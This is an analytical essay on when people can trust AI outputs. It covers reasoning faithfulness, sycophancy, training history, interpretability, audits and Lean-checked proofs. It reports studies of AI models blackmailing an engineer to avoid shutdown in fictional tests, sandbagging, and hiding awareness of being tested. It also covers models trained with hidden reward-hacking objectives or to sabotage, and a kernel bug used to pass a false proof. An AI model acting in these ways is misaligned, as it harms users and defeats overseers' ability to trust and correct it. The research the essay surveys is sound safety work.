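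In one example, DeepSeek-14B mistakenly flagged a program as able to write past the end of its allotted memory. Its analysis was that a "null" character in the middle of a text would make one function underestimate the text's length. In the program's language, a null character marks the end of a text, and the functions that copy the text also stop there, so they copy no more than the first function counted. The whole jury accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it.

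The jury failed to judge written reasoning as an argument, even though this doesn't require the reasoning to be faithful to what caused the answer. So the clinician can't assume that judging the argument is easy. A fluent paragraph with a false premise could fool her as well, particularly if she knows little pharmacology. Two human experts with the same information as the jury agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was hard but not hopeless. Li and colleagues accept that newer models will probably make better jurors.

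The second study returned to hints. The researchers gave DeepSeek-14B 398 factual questions, including a version of each in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. The model chose that option 112 times. It had answered 48 of those questions correctly without the endorsement, so the endorsement plausibly caused those errors. For example, it correctly said that a speech by Pope Urban II was about pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer.

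Another model, GPT-5.4, correctly sorted all 22 cases in a balanced sample into swayed and unswayed answers. But GPT-5.4 also had the correct answers, and anyone who had them could have got the same score without reading the reasoning, by checking whether each final answer was wrong.

The study also didn't establish that the reasoning was faithful. The reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of the selected cases, but a mention doesn't show how the endorsement affected the answer. Seven attempts to find a compact part of the model responsible for the effect also failed. Li and colleagues rightly say that these failures don't prove the reasoning unfaithful, because the effect might be spread throughout the model or their methods might be too weak.

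They propose that anyone making a claim about written reasoning should publish a "licensing statement" that names the property claimed, identifies the kind of reasoning the researchers examined, and marks each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their example, a university wants to audit a tutoring program based on DeepSeek-14B. The evidence would justify using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the program reached its answers. Even the monitor would be of little use to a university that has the correct answers.

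### What developers disclose

Outsiders depend on developers for much of the evidence about the best models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness", as Mayne and colleagues note. Developers now publish more. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 on five subjects:

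- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses
- how much reading the reasoning adds to watching the model's actions

All three companies received full marks for the last subject and partial marks for the other four. Davies and Bearman say that full reporting is feasible because at least one developer has reported on each subject. That is true only if partial reports count, since by their own grading nobody has fully reported on four of the five.

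They want developers to publish results from several kinds of faithfulness test, because reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways. Hint tests check for justifications that a model constructs for an answer it has already chosen. Altering the steps can reveal cases where the model needs to write something but the words don't describe the computation. Rewording the reasoning can reveal information hidden in the exact phrasing. No developer publishes a full set of these results. Anthropic's automated audits include a score for unfaithful reasoning. They still find some, but less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in research papers but doesn't cover it systematically in its safety reports.

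OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggested that its reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. The company also reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and said that Astra could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. The argument that hard tasks force a model to write down its steps therefore seems to apply to fewer tasks than before, though Xin's puzzle supports it for models with up to 14 billion weights. Google DeepMind likewise called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors, though it found Argon's reasoning legible and informative.

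The companies measure these things differently, mostly with private tests, so their scores can't be compared. Outsiders would need the raw reasoning to repeat the tests. Developers have some reason to withhold it, because competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They have occasionally shared it under agreed terms, for instance with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

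Most users see at most a summary of the written reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that summarising can remove signs of hesitation and changes of conclusion, and make the rest look more coherent than it was. The clinician can still check the pharmacology in a summary. But if the program's reasoning began with doubt that the drugs interact and then relied on her colleague's note instead, the summary may omit this.

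## What do training history and internal inspection add?

A summary of the program's reasoning may not show the clinician whether her colleague's note influenced the warning. She could also look at how the developers trained the program or what researchers find when they examine its internal workings. Either might give her a reason to believe the warning or remove one she already had. Removing a reason is easier, because a single fact about where a claim came from can be enough.

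### A red light

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished undercutting defeaters from rebutting ones. In his standard example, an object looks red, which is normally a good reason to believe that it is red. Then someone mentions that a red light is shining on it. White objects also look red under a red light, so the object's look is no longer much of a reason to believe that it is red. But red objects look red under that light too, so the light isn't evidence that the object is some other colour.

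Bayes' theorem gives a way to measure this. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose that in daylight 99% of red objects look red, and so do 1% of other objects. Seeing that an object looks red then multiplies the odds that it is red by 99. Under a strong red light, nearly everything looks red, so the multiplier is about 1 and the object's appearance barely changes the odds. An undercutting defeater, such as learning that the light is red, moves this multiplier towards 1, whereas a rebutting defeater is separate evidence that lowers the odds.

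### The debunking argument

Facts about training can work like the red light. Developers often reward a model for answers that human raters prefer, and raters can prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with its truth. This suggests an argument against believing the model:

1. Training rewarded the model for claims that pleased the rater, whether or not they were true.
2. So the model tends to make pleasing claims, whether or not they are true.
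3. This claim is a pleasing one, so the model would probably have made it even if it were false.
4. A claim that the model would probably have made either way is weak evidence for itself.
5. So the fact that the model made this claim is weak evidence that it is true.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because its explanation of why someone makes a claim doesn't assume that the claim is true. Some use the same kind of argument against moral beliefs, saying that evolution favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they were true.

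Suppose the clinician tells the model she thinks two drugs are safe together and asks it to confirm. If the model answers yes 95% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, a yes multiplies the odds that the drugs are safe together by only about 1.6. A prior chance of 50% would rise to 61%. If the model answered yes only 10% of the time when she was wrong, the chance would rise to 90%.

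The argument's weakest step is from the first premise to the second. If the raters were pharmacists who rejected every false statement, pleasing them required true answers, and a model trained that way could be very accurate. The argument works best on questions where the raters couldn't tell truth from falsehood, or wanted a particular answer. It also leaves out pre-training, in which the model learned about drugs from text with no rater to please.

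The third premise can fail too. The clinician wanted to add the antibiotic, and a model that told her what she wanted to hear would have approved it, so the argument gives her no reason to doubt a warning against it. But other people rated the model's answers during training. If they preferred cautious answers, the model may have learned to warn about too many drug pairs.

### When the pleasing answer is false

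Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) attributes it partly to reward hacking, in this case exploiting biases in reward models.

Li and colleagues measured something close to this in their experiment where a professor endorses a wrong answer. DeepSeek-14B chose the endorsed option on 28% of questions, and the endorsement probably turned about 12% of all its answers from right to wrong. This only partly supports the second premise, because an expert's opinion is evidence, and a sensible person who was unsure might also defer to it. The experiment also doesn't show that rewards from raters caused the deference, since the model could have learned it from ordinary text.

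A good reply to the debunking argument is that a strong record on the same kind of question can restore trust. Suppose 980 of a model's last 1,000 warnings were true. The model produced them after the same training, so whatever that training rewarded, it didn't prevent those 980 from being true.

This reply needs care, because a model can have a good record even if its claims carry no information. A model that warned about every pair of drugs would be right 98% of the time on a list where 98% of the pairs were dangerous. The clinician could reasonably believe its warnings about pairs from that list, but only because most of those pairs were dangerous. On a list of mostly safe pairs, most of its warnings would be false.

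A record that answers the debunking argument has to include cases where the pleasing answer is false. Suppose pharmacists ask a model about 200 dangerous drug pairs and 200 safe ones, and say each time that they believe the pair is safe. If the model warns about 190 of the dangerous pairs and 10 of the safe ones, a warning multiplies the odds that a pair is dangerous by 19. The clinician can then rely on the warning even if she knows that the developers rewarded only approval. The pharmacists should not be the people who rated the model in training, because the model may have learned to repeat their mistakes.

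### Inferring reliability from a recipe

A good training history might give a reason to believe a model, if a bad one can remove such a reason. For instance, a company could say that it trained its model on thousands of examples of honest answers. The strength of this reason depends on how far such training carries over to situations unlike the examples.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic by testing a model's actions, not its factual claims. In fictional scenarios, Claude had a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

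The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. They then tried examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values. Finally, they tried ordinary conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Training examples | Amount of text | Unethical choices on the tests |
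|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with better reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two recipes gave about the same score, but the model trained on advice did best in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Training on similar scenarios did not reduce bad behaviour in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had stopped using those scenarios for Opus 4.5.

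Knowing how a model was trained is useful here because it can show that a test score is misleading. Someone who learns that the developers trained a model on near-copies of the test should no longer take a 1% failure rate as good evidence about other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

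Inferring good behaviour from a good recipe is much harder. The advice conversations were produced in several stages, and in the last one Claude rewrote each response to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it. Without that rewriting, the rate of unethical choices was 19% instead of about 1%. Yet "trained on thoughtful ethical advice" would describe both versions. This is the generality problem again, since a recipe can belong to a successful type under one description and an unsuccessful type under a slightly more detailed one. The success of the advice conversations surprised even the researchers, who learned of it by testing the model.

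Other evidence on how well alignment training carries over is mixed. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods did carry over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

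These findings are compatible. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report the best methods from a search that kept whatever scored well, so their results show that some training carries over, but not that a typical recipe will. Inferring that a model is reliable from its training requires a generalisation such as "models trained this way usually behave well in new situations". Lindsey's statement is a reason to doubt that generalisation for alignment training as a whole. Only tests of models trained with a particular recipe can settle whether it holds for that recipe, and a hospital that has such tests for its own model can mostly ignore the recipe.

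### How a model adds

Training history applies to every answer a model gives, while internal inspection can focus on a single answer. Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of a model's computation produced a given output. Lindsey argues that this work is becoming more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

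Inspection can show that a model reached an answer by a different method from the one it describes. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly and explained its answer by the schoolbook method, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found two other calculations running in parallel. One was approximate, and combined "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

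To find this, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features". A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as "ends in 9". They traced which features influenced which others to produce the answer. The substitute only approximates the real model, so they tested their explanation by changing features in the real model and observing what it wrote.

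One of these tests used a list of academic references. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The last digit changed from 5 to 8, as it should if the features perform these additions. The result also shows that the model uses the same feature for very different tasks.

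Knowing this can give someone a reason to believe that 36 + 59 is 95 without counting the model's past successes. Suppose the model in effect picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate of 92. That number is 95. By arithmetic, this method must give the right answer whenever the last digit is right and the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, even for sums that nobody has tested.

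Testers still have to check whether the model gets the last digit right and keeps its estimates close enough, but knowing its method makes this much easier. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, but only 100 combinations of last digits. If the same features handle each combination wherever it occurs, testers can check the last-digit calculation with far fewer sums.

Claude's false account of its method doesn't count against the answer. The schoolbook method it described also gives 95, so the account still justifies the answer even though it misdescribes how Claude reached it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the account differs from the actual method because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do them by whatever method training happened to produce.

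Addition is an unusually easy case for inspection, because we already know what makes a method of adding correct. We learn less from inspection in medicine. The same researchers described to Claude a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested disturbed vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active though the question didn't name it. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits diseases of the bile system, whose features had also been active.

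So the suggestion did depend on a diagnosis. This gives a doctor some support for the suggestion, but she needs her own medical knowledge to judge whether the diagnosis was sensible. In another case, the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had compared two heart conditions or had just associated the symptoms with chest pain. They warn against using such methods to trust medical answers without experts. They estimate that the methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they tried, and the published examples are among the successes.

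### Seeing a reason to doubt

Inspection can also remove a reason to believe a particular answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude had to find the cosine of a large number. It wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the model. When they gave it a wrong hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there. This is an instance of sycophancy, and anyone who could see it would know not to treat Claude's agreement as support for the hint. The failure to find a calculation is weaker evidence, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model does and could have missed one.

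Internal inspection may also reveal when a model is inventing facts. When someone asks Claude about a person, features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, this suppression can still happen, and Claude makes something up. Researchers deliberately caused this error with an unknown name, Michael Batkin, and Claude said that he played chess. If the same error happens with a familiar drug name, a tool that detected it could warn the clinician about that answer, even if the model's record on other drugs was excellent.

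A model's whole test record can be unreliable if the model recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on a test of misaligned behaviour, but researchers found internal signs that it recognised the test. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, the score rose to 8% when they suppressed those signs. Altering a model's internal activity might have other effects, so 8% isn't necessarily its rate in ordinary use, but the increase is a good reason not to rely on the 0%.

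### Looking for a planted flaw

All of this assumes that the inspection is accurate, which researchers can check only when they already know what is inside the model. One way to know is to train something into it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a group at Anthropic secretly trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when it knew the ratings were flawed. In effect, they deliberately made the first two premises of the debunking argument true. The model went on to exploit flaws it had not practised on in training.

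Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its flaw, and three found it. The teams could study the model's behaviour and training data as well as its internal activity, so the result isn't a test of interpretability alone. The model tended not to reveal its goal when asked, but the researchers found features related to that goal when they inspected its internal activity.

Three out of four is a good result, but it comes from very little data, and all four attempts concerned the same flaw in the same model. If the teams' attempts were independent, a 95% interval for the success rate would run from 19% to 99%. Researchers have since built larger collections of known cases. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours they don't disclose, including sycophantic deference, and used it to compare auditing tools.

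A newer tool shows why such testing is necessary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewarded the pair for accurate reconstruction but did not directly reward true descriptions, so the debunking argument applies to the tool as well. A description could help the second copy reconstruct the activity without meaning what a human reader takes it to mean.

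The reason to believe the tool is again its track record, since it has been right where people could check it. Automated investigators equipped with it did better than others at examining a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The researchers also used other methods to check what the tool found in Claude Opus 4.6, including signs that the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models in favour of work whose progress it can measure by experiment.

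This record, like any other, may not extend to new cases. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave investigators five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions, and the investigators could not reliably identify them. Flaws that arise naturally might be harder or easier to find than planted ones. In January 2026, Anthropic tested its audits on three models that it had trained to sabotage the company's work. It hadn't trained them to avoid detection, which a more dangerous model might learn to do.

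How well auditors' record on planted flaws extends to natural ones matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden natural flaw, and the auditors never raise false alarms. If they would find 75% of such flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2.7%. If they find 75% of planted flaws but only 25% of natural ones, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7.7%.

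## Can a claim be justified by checking it directly?

A hospital that can't be sure its auditors would catch a hidden flaw can still check the model's claims one at a time. The clinician does this when she looks up warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole in a drug reference. If the reference lists the interaction, she has a good reason to believe the model's warning, even if the developers trained the model to please people and most of its other warnings are false.

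But her check is only as good as the reference, which she trusts mainly because of its reputation. Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a computer can test every step of a proof. If a direct check can ever justify a claim without the other grounds, it should be able to in mathematics.

### Two problems that AI settled

In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers maps at least one line into itself. Such a line is an "invariant subspace", and mathematicians use these subspaces to break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces. The invariant subspace problem is whether every "bounded" transformation, meaning one that never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor, also has an invariant subspace in the standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles are defined. The subspace must be "closed", meaning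 it contains its own limits, and it can't be just the zero vector or the whole space.

Several good mathematicians have got the invariant subspace problem wrong. According to the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in January 2013 that the answer was yes, but someone found a gap in their proof within days and they withdrew it. In 2023, Per Enflo posted a 13-page paper that also argued for yes. Brownlowe (2023), in *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*, remarked that experts usually refute attempts on famous problems quickly. Enflo, however, had one of the best track records on this problem, having helped to settle the same question for a wider class of spaces, called Banach spaces, in the 1980s.

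On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page proof, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. An internal model had found the argument on November 14, and Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it. Anthropic also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Someone who went by track record in 2023 would have believed Enflo's claim that such a subspace always exists.

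The other problem is how fast a computer can multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ multiplications. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371 by 2024. Many expected the best possible value to be 2, but OpenAI's model proved that it is exactly 9/4. Human researchers have re-proved that 9/4 is achievable, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) works through that half of the result again. The proof of the other half, that nothing faster exists, takes up a 111-page paper and depends on several companion papers. OpenAI formalized the value of the exponent in Lean.

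### What a proof checker checks

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that every multiple of 4 is even. She first defines n as a multiple of 4 if n = 4k for some whole number k, and as even if n = 2m for some whole number m. Then she states the theorem. She proves it by taking m = 2k, and Lean checks that 4k = 2 × 2k follows from the rules of arithmetic. This check doesn't depend on who thought of m = 2k, or why.

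Nobody writes a long proof at this level of detail by hand. People use helper programs called tactics to fill in steps, and increasingly they use language models. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains why this is safe. The helpers must produce a complete derivation, and a separate program, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules. A bad tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't make a false theorem pass unless the kernel is faulty.

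The kernel's approval can still mislead someone who doesn't look at what the proof depends on. A Lean user can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and come back to it later, or add a new axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
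| Tick marks in the editor | The kernel accepted this theorem, given everything it builds on |
| A list of axioms | Reveals gaps or unusual assumptions anywhere in that material |
| Replaying the stored proof | Catches code that slipped a theorem past the kernel |
| The program comparator | Catches altered definitions, hostile code and bugs in a single kernel |

To use comparator, someone trustworthy first writes the statement in a separate file, with "sorry" where the proof should go. The prover submits a file with the proof filled in. The program then confirms that the two statements and all the definitions they use match, that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, and that several independently written kernels accept it.

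The manual recommends comparator for proofs that might be "malicious", and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. This is sensible even if the model doesn't intend to cheat. A model that makes thousands of attempts and is rewarded for acceptance could stumble on a bug that an honest mathematician would never trigger, which would be reward hacking. So a claim's origin still affects how strict the check should be.

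### The statement still needs a reader

Lean can verify that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant to prove. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, a Lean version of the problem, shows how easily the two can differ. It requires the space to have at least two dimensions. In a one-dimensional space, the only subspaces are the zero vector and the whole space, so no operator has an invariant subspace of the required kind. Without that requirement, "multiply every number by 2" would have been a counterexample, and Lean would have accepted it even though it would not have settled the famous problem.

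According to Anthropic's own files, no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that a separate document lists the differences. For example, the Lean version builds the operator with a different kind of limit, and one estimate has an extra factor of two. These differences seem to affect only the proof of the theorem, so they are a reason to be careful with individual lines of the paper but not with its answer.

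Outsiders can compare the statements themselves. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the site rebuilt the Lean proof from source and ran it through three checkers, which all accepted it. The auditors also traced the statement back to its basic definitions and confirmed that it concerns a Hilbert space. A Lean proof about Banach spaces would have been correct, but the result was already known.

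They then deleted the word "closed", which makes the theorem false. For any nonzero vector x and operator T, the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form an invariant subspace that cannot fill an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. A sound checker should therefore reject the altered theorem, and Lean did.

This is a good test because it shows that the check can distinguish a true claim from a very similar false one. Goldman once held that knowledge requires this ability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* recounts an example in which Henry points at a real barn in a region full of fake barn fronts. He doesn't know that it is a barn, because he would have believed the same thing in front of a fake. A checker that accepted the theorem both with and without "closed" would fail Goldman's condition in the same way.

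The Lean statement about matrix multiplication is narrower than the paper's. Maier points out that it covers only methods that add, subtract and multiply, whereas the paper also allows division. For most purposes this difference doesn't matter, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. Lean verified the exponent but not the whole paper, because the check doesn't cover the paper's minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every size of table.

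Even so, a person has far less to read than before. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Someone reading one line a second without a break would need about five months to read the code. The theorem itself fits in one line: aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

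### Is it a proof if nobody can read it?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised this question in 1979 about the four-colour theorem, according to which any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through far more cases than a person could check by hand. Tymoczko argued that a mathematician can survey a traditional proof from beginning to end, and that nobody had surveyed this one. Mathematicians believed the unsurveyed part because of a computer's output, which is more like the result of an experiment.

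Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. Simon proves many results in the ordinary way, and later starts announcing others without proof. The Martians find that he is always right, so they begin to write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" had much the same logical role, though we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

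Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that people can get a priori knowledge, which doesn't rest on experience, from a computer's proof. A person needs her eyes to read the output, but she also needs them to read a proof on paper, and nobody counts her eyesight as evidence for the theorem. Burge holds that people have a default right to believe any apparently rational source, much like the right anti-reductionists say people have to believe witnesses.

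Burge may be right about what kind of knowledge this is, but that makes little difference to how confident someone should be. A computer can go wrong on either view, and evidence that it has would be a defeater. Tymoczko's comparison is also weaker for a modern proof checker than it was for Appel and Haken's program. The Martians can't examine Simon, but anyone can read the kernel's rules, write another kernel and run the same proof through it.

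Traditional proofs are also less secure than the contrast suggests. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues describe a striking difference between how mathematicians define a proof and how they use one. By definition, each step follows from earlier ones by strict rules, but in practice a proof is usually an argument that convinces other experts. Gallardo and Cowen's proof convinced other experts for only a few days.

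### A false proof that passed

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that this is false. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the proof. The proof was wrong and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

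When the kernel processed a certain kind of definition, part of the definition disappeared before the kernel checked it. A program could hide an invalid expression there and use it to prove a contradiction. In Lean's logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so one such bug is enough to "prove" anything. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the bug could get past comparator too. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had another, and a single proof could exploit both.

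Lean proofs still have value despite the kernel bug. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* notes that someone could trigger the bug only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, since Lean's ordinary input checks catch the invalid expression. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, and people can rerun old proofs on the corrected version. The outside audit of Claude's proof used Lean 4.34.1, which came out after the fix.

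Trust in a checker such as Lean rests partly on its track record, which has limits. Lean's long success with proofs by honest mathematicians is weaker evidence about proofs that a person or search procedure has optimized to pass. Lean's design is another reason to trust it, because a small program with fixed rules has fewer places for bugs than a language model does. But people believe that small programs have fewer bugs because of their experience with programs, so this reason also depends on a track record.

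Most people who believe a Lean-checked theorem haven't run Lean themselves. In Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher presumes that an OpenAI proof building on their earlier paper is correct because there is "supposedly a Lean formalization", and expects to need time to digest it. This is sensible, but the researcher is relying on testimony that someone else has checked the proof directly.

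### Models as checkers

Most mathematics isn't written in Lean, and a claim like "Warfarin interacts with this antibiotic" isn't a theorem, so a proof checker can't test either directly. One compromise is to translate ordinary reasoning into something that a tool can test. In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025), one language model rewrote solutions in a simple formal language, and another judged each step with the help of algebra and logic software. On one set of solutions, 89.5% of which were right, the system's verdicts were correct 95.7% of the time. This is a modest gain over approving every solution, which would have been correct about 89.5% of the time. The software is dependable, but the translation may not be. If a model corrects a false step while translating it, the software will test the corrected step instead of the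 original.

DeepSeek went further and let a model judge whole proofs written in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with experts who gave each proof a score s: 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the score. If the verifier predicted s′, its reward for accuracy was

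1 − |s′ − s|

With this reward, the verifier can get full marks for assessing a flawed proof by giving it the right score and inventing a fault. Rewarding a maths answer regardless of its steps has the same weakness. The team therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses, and trained a "meta-verifier" on those ratings to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

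The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores were as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier produced both quality figures, and training had rewarded the verifier for analyses that the meta-verifier rated highly. Experts might have found a smaller improvement.

The team also trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, revised the best ones, and continued for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

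### Are 64 passes independent?

If the checks are independent, 64 passes are very strong evidence. A check that catches a given flaw only 10% of the time will miss it 64 times in a row with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But the same model wrote the proof and did all the checks. If it doesn't understand why a step is invalid, it may approve that step every time.

Suppose half of the candidate proofs are flawed, and 5% of the flawed ones contain an error that the model can never detect. Each check has a 10% chance of catching any other error, and the model never rejects a sound proof. Among the proofs that pass 64 checks, about 4.9% will be flawed. A thousand more checks would lower this only to 4.8%, because the model can't detect nearly all of the remaining flaws. The search could make matters worse because it revises proofs until one passes, and a proof can pass just as well when a revision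 hides an error from the model as when it removes the error.

How often this happens has to be tested, and the first results are good. Experts graded the best proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from a Chinese olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition, where the model scored 118 out of 120 and the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks and that, for the other problems, the model typically identified real faults in its own proofs. If no flawed proof passed all 64 checks, then all 20 proofs that passed were correct. Even so, by the earlier formula, the share of flawed proofs among those that pass could be as high as 14%.

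Models do much worse at judging research proposals, which lack the clear rules of a proof. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, a 95% interval for that model runs from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 69%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

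Asking the same model 65 times and taking the majority answer wouldn't help much, because the runs probably share most of their preferences. A majority vote of 65 independent judges, each right 60% of the time, would be right about 95% of the time. A better score would also be hard to interpret, because the label records what experts thought of a proposal, and they could be wrong about which research would succeed.

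### Does the origin of a verified claim matter?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski compares true beliefs to cups of espresso. A reliable machine is worth having because it usually makes good espresso, but a good cup from it is no better than an equally good cup from an unreliable machine. This is a problem for reliabilists who want to explain why knowledge is better than a belief that merely happens to be true. If reliability is valuable only because it tends to produce truth, it seems to add nothing once the belief is true.

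Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson reply that someone with a reliable process is also likely to get the truth next time. That is a good reason to want the better espresso machine, but it doesn't improve the cup already made. Similarly, if Lean has verified a theorem, the reliability of the model that found it matters mostly for the model's other claims. Maier mentions that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts in October after someone found a sign error. None of them had been formalized. The withdrawals are a reason to be careful with the company's other unformalized proofs, but they hardly affect the case for the exponent 9/4.

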